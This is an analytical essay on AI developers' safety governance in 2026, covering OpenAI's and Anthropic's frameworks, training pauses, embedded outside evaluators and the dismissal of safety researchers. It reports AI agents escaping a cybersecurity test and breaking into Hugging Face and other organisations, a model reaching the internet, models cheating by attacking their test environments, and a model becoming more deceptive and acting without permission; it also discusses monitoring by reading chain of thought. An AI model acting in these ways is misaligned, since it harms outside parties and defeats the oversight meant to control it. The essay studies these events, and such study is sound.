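The rules are strictest at release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the public can use a model rated High, but it restricts development only for a model rated Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. The concern with internal use is that the models might evade human oversight. Google DeepMind reviews large-scale internal use only for models that could speed up AI research. Companies do test models during training, as METR found, but a test works as a stopping rule only if someone is required to stop after a bad result.

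OpenAI has since added checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement seems optional. A team can still start working towards a new capability without such a review.

All three frameworks start from an ability that a model has or is about to have, and a company that crosses a threshold has to add protections. None of them includes a decision about whether to pursue the ability. OpenAI tracks AI that improves itself as one of three dangers, yet the company is openly trying to build an automated AI researcher. Its framework can require precautions during that work, but it never requires anyone to reconsider the goal.

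These rules almost entirely omit ethics. Besides self-improvement, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical dangers and cybersecurity, and it counts a harm as severe only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the list and left it to other policies. Training a model on writers' work without their consent, or releasing one that treats job applicants unfairly, would not trigger any of the thresholds. The narrow scope has some justification, because a committee that had to judge everything about a model might judge the most dangerous things badly. But the companies have no equivalent procedure for ethical concerns that sets the consequences of a bad finding in advance.

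The frameworks also have escape clauses. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise. Anthropic had added a similar provision the year before.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 contained the clearest stopping rule any developer had published. It defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own precautions, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Staff had to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold. If Anthropic could not meet the precautions for the next level, it had to pause training of more powerful models until it could. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly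 that it risked catastrophe, but not for ordinary commercial competition.

Anthropic loosened the rule in stages. In October 2024 it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the danger. In May 2025, about a week before it applied third-level protections to Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring third-level security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it dropped the general commitment to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a rollback. Anthropic would now delay development only if the danger was serious and it had a significant lead over its competitors. It also promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, and it separately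 listed the precautions it thought the whole industry should take.

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful can no longer study the newest models. The company also said that its tests were less clear than it had hoped, because it was often hard to show that a model was safely below a threshold. Governments had not introduced the rules it had expected. Some of the security it had planned for later levels was beyond any private company, since researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had judged that nobody could yet reliably keep out the most capable state hackers. By this reasoning, keeping the promise might have meant stopping indefinitely while nobody else did.

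Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that he understood the change but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Other critics argued that a promise to stop is easy to keep while models are weak, and that Anthropic dropped its promise when it was becoming likely to matter.

The new condition also lets closely matched developers continue even if each would gladly pause if the other did. If two developers adopt it, both regard six months as a significant lead, and one is two months ahead, neither has to pause. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a narrow lead also makes teams take the fewest precautions, so the commitment lapses when it is most needed. A safety finding was supposed to outweigh competition under the 2023 policy, but Anthropic has stated in advance, in version 3.0, that competition can outweigh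 the finding. Anthropic could fairly reply that it would probably have broken the old promise under pressure anyway, and that outsiders are better off knowing.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state sued over the incident and that OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot". The attack happened during testing, when OpenAI's framework required the least of the company. OpenAI had been monitoring its largest reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of frontier models, but not every experiment in which a model could use tools.

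OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response on 18 August. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, and then let this work resume one project at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

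Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of the trigger. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited its 7 August finding that Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, might be Critical. It later wrote that it had paused the training after the incident, in line with a commitment to slow or stop when it could not make a system safe enough. OpenAI did not identify who made the decision in either of its two main posts on the pause, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety staff forced the pause or only carried it out.

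OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. It estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. But Fortune reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The pause therefore fell far short of halting capability research, though the largest runs could still have been delayed, because a single frontier run can use more chips than thousands of small experiments.

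It is unclear whether a written rule required the pause. According to Fortune, the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. OpenAI went beyond that commitment by pausing training on its latest models generally, but fell short of it by allowing some training of Astra to continue in more secure surroundings. Its posts don't give dates for the two-week pause, which may have begun before anyone thought Astra might be Critical. OpenAI restarted the largest run four days before it publicly confirmed the rating. It said the necessary safeguards were in place by then, but it had written the requirements itself and judged that it had met them.

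Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced it was rewriting the framework, as models were reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023. Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster gives reason to be suspicious of a company that revises its limits just as it reaches them. However, the changes OpenAI has described so far mostly tighten the rules, with monitoring and alignment checks earlier in development. The new monitoring also has a small stopping rule. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

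### Limits on Astra and on Anthropic's training

Astra's release in September 2026 is the decision that followed most directly from a written rule. The Critical rating required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to build them. The length of the delay is uncertain because OpenAI had not announced a release date. OpenAI also restricted advanced cybersecurity work, an area where Astra had improved greatly, to selected testers, and so gave up some early customers for it.

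OpenAI ran one of its tests in direct response to the July incident. Researchers gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, cheated in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model that never fails in a test can still fail in use. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, for example, seeing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and agents may attempt thousands of tasks in a day.

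Anthropic made a similar decision that summer. In a post of 31 August, it said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. By then its policy no longer contained a general promise to pause, but the company still paused part of its training.

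### Decisions since September

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access and used a public chatbot. This time it paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from the strengthened environments. The agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a flaw in software that many other companies use. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the restart on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

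During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that had become more deceptive and more inclined to act without permission. Its training was not among those that had been stopped. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, as thezvi notes, so the cancellation ended the product but not the research programme. Less than a month earlier, the company had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Its successor's failure is a good reason to test every version afresh.

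Anthropic's delay of pre-training, which Amodei announced at the end of November, is the earliest of these decisions in a model's life. The company had decided to require higher security and alignment standards before training its next generation of models. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from capability teams, to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many were serious, but it suggests that its security needed work. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than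 a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

| Decision in 2026 | Trigger | Length | Main cost | Required by a written rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models | Hugging Face incident, and signs that Astra was Critical | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Delay to frontier research, extra computing for monitoring | Partly |
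| OpenAI delays Astra and limits access | Critical rating in cybersecurity | Several weeks for the delay, no fixed end for the limits | Later release and fewer early customers | Yes |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Probably break-ins by its own models | Several weeks | Not published | No general rule remained |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Delay to frontier research | Only by a general commitment |
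| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Permanent for this version | A planned product | OpenAI's public explanations cite none |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Part of its lead, and staff moved from capability work | No |

Only the limits on Astra follow clearly from a threshold that a company had published beforehand. In the other cases, executives mostly used their own judgement. The table gives some support to the theory of decoupling, which predicts that the people who run training will make the same choices with or without a framework, though executives here were more cautious than their rules required. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in November it delayed its next model anyway. The delay is reassuring about Anthropic's intentions that month, but executives can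 also reverse a decision that no rule required. Amodei has not published the standard that the company must meet before January, so nobody outside could object if it began training without meeting it.

### Whether the pauses refute insulation

OpenAI stopped runs of reinforcement learning, the stage at which its models gain many of their abilities, and Anthropic postponed a model that did not yet exist. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that safety deliberation has no effect on capability research, and they contradict the weaker claim that it has an effect only at release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, saw the August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future.

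The August pause, and probably Anthropic's pause of some environments, came after the companies' models had caused harm, while the September pause followed an escape that OpenAI says it contained. A company whose software has just attacked another firm would have to stop and repair it even if it cared only about lawsuits and customers, so these pauses are weaker evidence that safety arguments influence companies on their own. This objection doesn't apply to the other three decisions, which followed tests or, in Anthropic's case, a new standard. The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 had also acted before anyone was hurt.

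OpenAI's two general pauses were also short, lasting 14 and 11 days, while the biologists waited about seven months for the meeting at Asilomar. But a pause should last as long as the repairs take, and Toner similarly argued that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard. If 11 days were enough to close the gaps, a longer pause would have achieved little. The short pauses would be damning only if OpenAI restarted before the work was finished, which remains possible because METR and Redwood's repairs are unverified.

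A more serious objection is that most of the evidence comes from the companies. They chose what to announce and when, and a reputation for caution helps a business with regulators, investors and nervous customers. Staff transfers and a cancelled product are harder to fake than a statement of concern, since employees and journalists would notice if they hadn't happened. But outsiders can't check what would have happened otherwise. A training run that is "on hold" might have had to wait for chips anyway, and a six-week delay is weak evidence of caution unless the original date was realistic.

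Even taken at face value, the six decisions were all about how to continue safely. OpenAI wanted better isolation, monitoring and alignment before continuing, and Anthropic wanted better security. None of the decisions involved a company publicly reconsidering whether it should build the next model, and none was about bias, labour, consent or the distribution of power. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that safety concerns can change the timing and conditions of capability research, but they provide no evidence that ethical concerns can.

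OpenAI later used the pause to argue for common rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it chose to pause despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning its promise in February. Both companies say that caution puts them at a disadvantage to competitors, and both were sometimes cautious anyway, but neither claims that it could stop alone for long.

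### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed a more demanding rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. With a safety case, the people who want to proceed must show that the system is acceptably safe, whereas under a capability threshold, work generally continues until someone finds a danger.

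卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the procedure would work:

1. The training team writes an argument covering three subjects: how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
2. A person from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review both documents. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.
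4. During the run, an urgent alert that nobody acknowledges within a set time pauses the training automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The leaders of a training run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. The board's Safety and Security Committee could read the documents, and auditors would get enough access to check them. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

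A concern raised under this procedure would reach the decision-makers while the decision was still open, and the dissent report would make raising concerns part of someone's job. A head of safety with a veto would have much more standing than the Superalignment team had when it asked for chips. But she would still be using that veto against colleagues with power over her career, since OpenAI had put its safety organisation under research that summer. The automatic pause is better protected from this pressure because it doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to object.

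The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They also wouldn't cover a decision to start pre-training, which is the one Anthropic postponed. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft would be hard. It resumed training three days later, and neither the Tribune nor the Straits Times mentions a safety case in its account of the restart. By November the company was listing safety cases among its new processes, but it had not shown outsiders an example of one that had stopped a run.

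Written safety arguments can also become a formality. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that executives now decide under growing time pressure and that AI systems increasingly write the documents. A safety case could then read well without anyone having understood it. Barrett and colleagues propose requiring decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, predict what follows from it and say what would change their minds. Decision-makers would also have to record what they don't understand. The researchers applied the method to two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company, but have not yet questioned a real executive.

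Even an executive who fully understands a safety case has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. This is Rudner's problem of how much evidence is enough, and OpenAI's proposal leaves that decision to the company's own leaders.

In early December, according to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would also have to prove their safeguards sufficient each time a model was about to cross a set level. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing, and that society should decide how far to let it go. Of the proposals here, this one comes closest to addressing whether a company should pursue a capability at all. They left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

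The limits would also need a measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Models gain much of that reasoning ability through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused twice in 2026, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss much of the progress from that training.

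## Employee dissent and outside inspection

When OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work in 2026, their own executives decided how long to stop and when the repairs were good enough. Employees who thought the executives had decided badly could appeal to a board committee, but the committee depends on managers for much of its information. If an appeal fails, staff can only protest, resign or talk to someone outside the company.

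### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means leaving it, and voice means trying to change it by complaining or protesting. Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so they no longer complained, and the state covered the lost income.

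An AI developer can lose its critics in the same way. If the most worried researchers resign, the rest are less likely to object to the next decision. Hirschman thought loyalty could keep critics from leaving long enough for them to speak up, and that managers listen most when they believe the critics might really leave. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, and the threat worked. But they wanted their chief executive back, and no group that large is known to have threatened to leave over a training run.

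An employee who resigns loses pay, unvested shares, and access to information that goes out of date within months. One who objects internally loses less at first but can end up being dismissed. Internal dissent can also become routine. Hirschman drew on an account of Lyndon Johnson's White House, where officials who opposed the Vietnam War became the recognised dissenters. Colleagues listened politely but discounted their views because they were predictable. A safety researcher whose job is to object could be discounted in the same way, as could whoever writes the dissent report that OpenAI proposed for its training runs.

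Hirschman also saw why such people stay. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, whereas a customer who gives up a bad car is rid of it. Likewise, a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone does not become safer by changing jobs. This gives people who leave a reason to keep arguing in public. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and other global problems, argues that such pressure has achieved a lot for little effort. He says many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and managers fear that staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. His argument depends on talented people being scarce. The threat to leave will lose force if AI systems take over more of the research, as Anthropic's automation index suggests they are doing.

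### Silence clauses and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later estimated how many safety staff had left, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed, he had not known about the clause, and OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had removed the requirement to stay silent and the power to cancel shares because he wanted employees to feel comfortable raising concerns.

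Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that June under the title *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary protection for whistleblowers covers illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

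1. Companies would not stop anyone from criticising them over risks, or punish critics by taking away their shares.
2. Staff could report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. Current and former staff could discuss risks in public if they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

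OpenAI met much of the first request when it dropped the silence clauses, and that October it published its policy on raising concerns. The fourth request was the hardest for any company to accept, because employees would decide when the other channels had failed. OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks that April, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on that team. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

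### A petition about pace

In July 2026 employees of several major AI developers signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Whereas the signatories of 2024 had asked for freedom to describe dangers, these employees wanted an international effort to slow AI development, including at their own companies, so that safety research could keep up. At OpenAI alone, 394 people signed, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

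The request concerned the whole industry, so no single company could grant it. Addressing the whole industry made sense if competition is what overrides safety concerns, but it also made the idea easy for executives to endorse. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, recounts that Amodei and Altman both supported pacing in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn public attention to the subject. Their support did not commit either of them to slowing down alone.

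It is hard to connect any research decision to the petition. OpenAI attributed its August and September pauses to escaped agents and the dangers of its own models. Anthropic's delay of pre-training comes closest to what the signatories wanted because, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted it. Hundreds of worried colleagues may have made that decision easier, but a six-week delay at one company is far from an international slowdown.

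### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of the people who worked on these questions. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing". Mikita Balesni studied misaligned models, which do not behave as their developers intend.

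Korbak and Balesni also studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed models that would reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal asking companies not to make this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, after getting permission to speak to Greenblatt, gave him a version without company secrets.

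On 1 September The Information claimed that Astra used a more powerful technique that revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Hindustan Times reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

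In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and mission council, Korbak and colleagues deny leaking the story and say they do not know who did. They add that the leak damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak says he tried to follow rules the company was still writing, in an unprecedented investigation. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the company to end this access but it did not, and that she reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about a memo to the board, which the company never raised with them. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators, to avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and to state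 clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduces. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They did not say what the breach was, because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They denied that the three had lost their jobs for raising concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and promised to keep forgiving mistakes made in good faith. They agreed that keeping models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

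Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three gave away confidential information, or identified the source of The Information's story. Greenblatt denies being the source. OpenAI has not described the further breach, so outsiders can't judge how serious it was, but OpenAI has a fair reason for silence if a description would reveal the secret it was protecting. There is no direct evidence that managers wanted to punish safety advocacy, though Balesni believes they did. Wiblin finds the stated reasons weak, and suspicious because they differed from person to person, but a single investigation could uncover different violations by different people.

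Both accounts might be largely true. OpenAI told Korbak he had dealt with METR in the wrong way, according to the Associated Press (2026), while he maintains that talking to METR was his job. Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice among engineers, as he says, but they also prevent an employer from checking what its staff have shared. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal and that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. If the rules for working with outsiders were unclear, managers could honestly have seen a breach in what the researchers considered normal cooperation.

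The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, since researchers who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them. The three could still criticise OpenAI by name within days of losing their jobs. That is an improvement since 2024, because the old silence clauses would have made such criticism very expensive for anyone who had signed them.

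### Six days inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually tested models remotely, as METR (2026) did with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI also provided a version without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Evaluators in this position can see how a model behaves in their tests, but they must rely on the company to tell them what happened during training or which warnings its staff ignored.

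Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access to some of its staff, models and records. There were small precedents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) noted that Anthropic had given Greenblatt employee-level access. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to a three-week pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, where they worked under escort and could not independently disclose what the company had redacted.

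The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was the most prominent early test of outside inspection. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, a METR contractor, at first had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that these agents often missed key details or produced confident mistakes. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Greenblatt had no reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of his own investigation.

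OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. The investigators had only a few days of limited inspection, but they published a detailed report in late August. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that the report had shocked him, and it contributed to his resignation from Anthropic days later. His warning then helped bring pacing to the attention of the chief executives and contributed to a wider debate.

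### Anthropic's terms

In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and how well aligned its models were, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Altman responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access at OpenAI. Reuters later reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic apparently became more flexible as negotiations went on.

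Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes fairly close to the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (a model's basic design). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may dispute them in public without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company has also encouraged staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

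Anthropic reserves this access for evaluators in the highest of three tiers. Those in the lowest tier answer a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.

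Anthropic compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But bank inspectors work for the state, and a bank can't choose or remove them. Anthropic selected METR and could presumably end the arrangement, though it would have to explain why. METR has criticised the company before, finding in its May review that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development.

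### What OpenAI signed in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations that work on understanding or testing AI models. The announcement, the assessors' own posts and the extracts that thezvi collected show that the four assignments differ considerably.

| Assessor | Subject | Time | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
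| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models, copies saved during training, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase limited to that run | Saved copies of the model, records of its attempts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, test results and safety case documents |
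| Goodfire | Debugging and alignment during training | Continuing collaboration | The internal workings of models |

The Apollo agreement reveals the most about daily conditions. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about 500 working days on it, compared with 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

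Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot do so simply to hide bad news. If Apollo learns something in conversation with staff, such as an engineer's remark that a monitoring tool was broken for a month, it can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the pilot.

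The other agreements have different weaknesses. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. A second METR assessment, which would cover monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* points out, although it will also publish some findings. Goodfire could improve a training run while it is under way, but its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

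### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This is the most damaging restriction because the employees with the most reason to approach an outsider, those whose managers have dismissed their concerns, also have the most to lose if those managers find out.

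thezvi welcomed the agreements as credible work that nobody had forced OpenAI to accept, but objected that none of the assessors would examine whether the company follows its own safety rules. Amodei had promised just such a check at Anthropic. Balesni, recalling his last week at OpenAI, said that outside auditors were then bargaining over small improvements in access, and that none of his colleagues could explain why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

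OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to interview people not on the list, and can request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was providing deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are reasonable points about a first attempt. An evaluator with unrestricted access could take valuable secrets to a rival, and a short pilot may reveal problems that would be harder to correct in a permanent arrangement. But when Altman described employee-like access, he did not say it would come later.

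Access matters because Apollo has to test claims that something did not happen, such as that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. If a company used a model in 200 internal projects and it misbehaved in four, assessors who examined 50 projects chosen at random would have about a 31% chance of missing all four. If the company chose the 50, nobody could calculate that chance, because staff might have left out the troubling ones, even by accident. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether models could act against users. If so, an inconclusive report would be poor evidence that models could not act against users.

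### Whether concerns arrive in time

The dispute over readable reasoning is the best test of whether employees' concerns influence research. Balesni and his colleagues raised it inside OpenAI while the company could still change the design of future models. They had the expertise to make the case and could reach the chief scientist, a board member and a senior executive, so at least some people at OpenAI heard safety objections before release. No public evidence shows that their arguments changed a design. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI not to make models harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety. The company supported an industry-wide commitment but did not promise to hold back on its own. It seems to have heard the concerns and overridden them, rather than been insulated from them.

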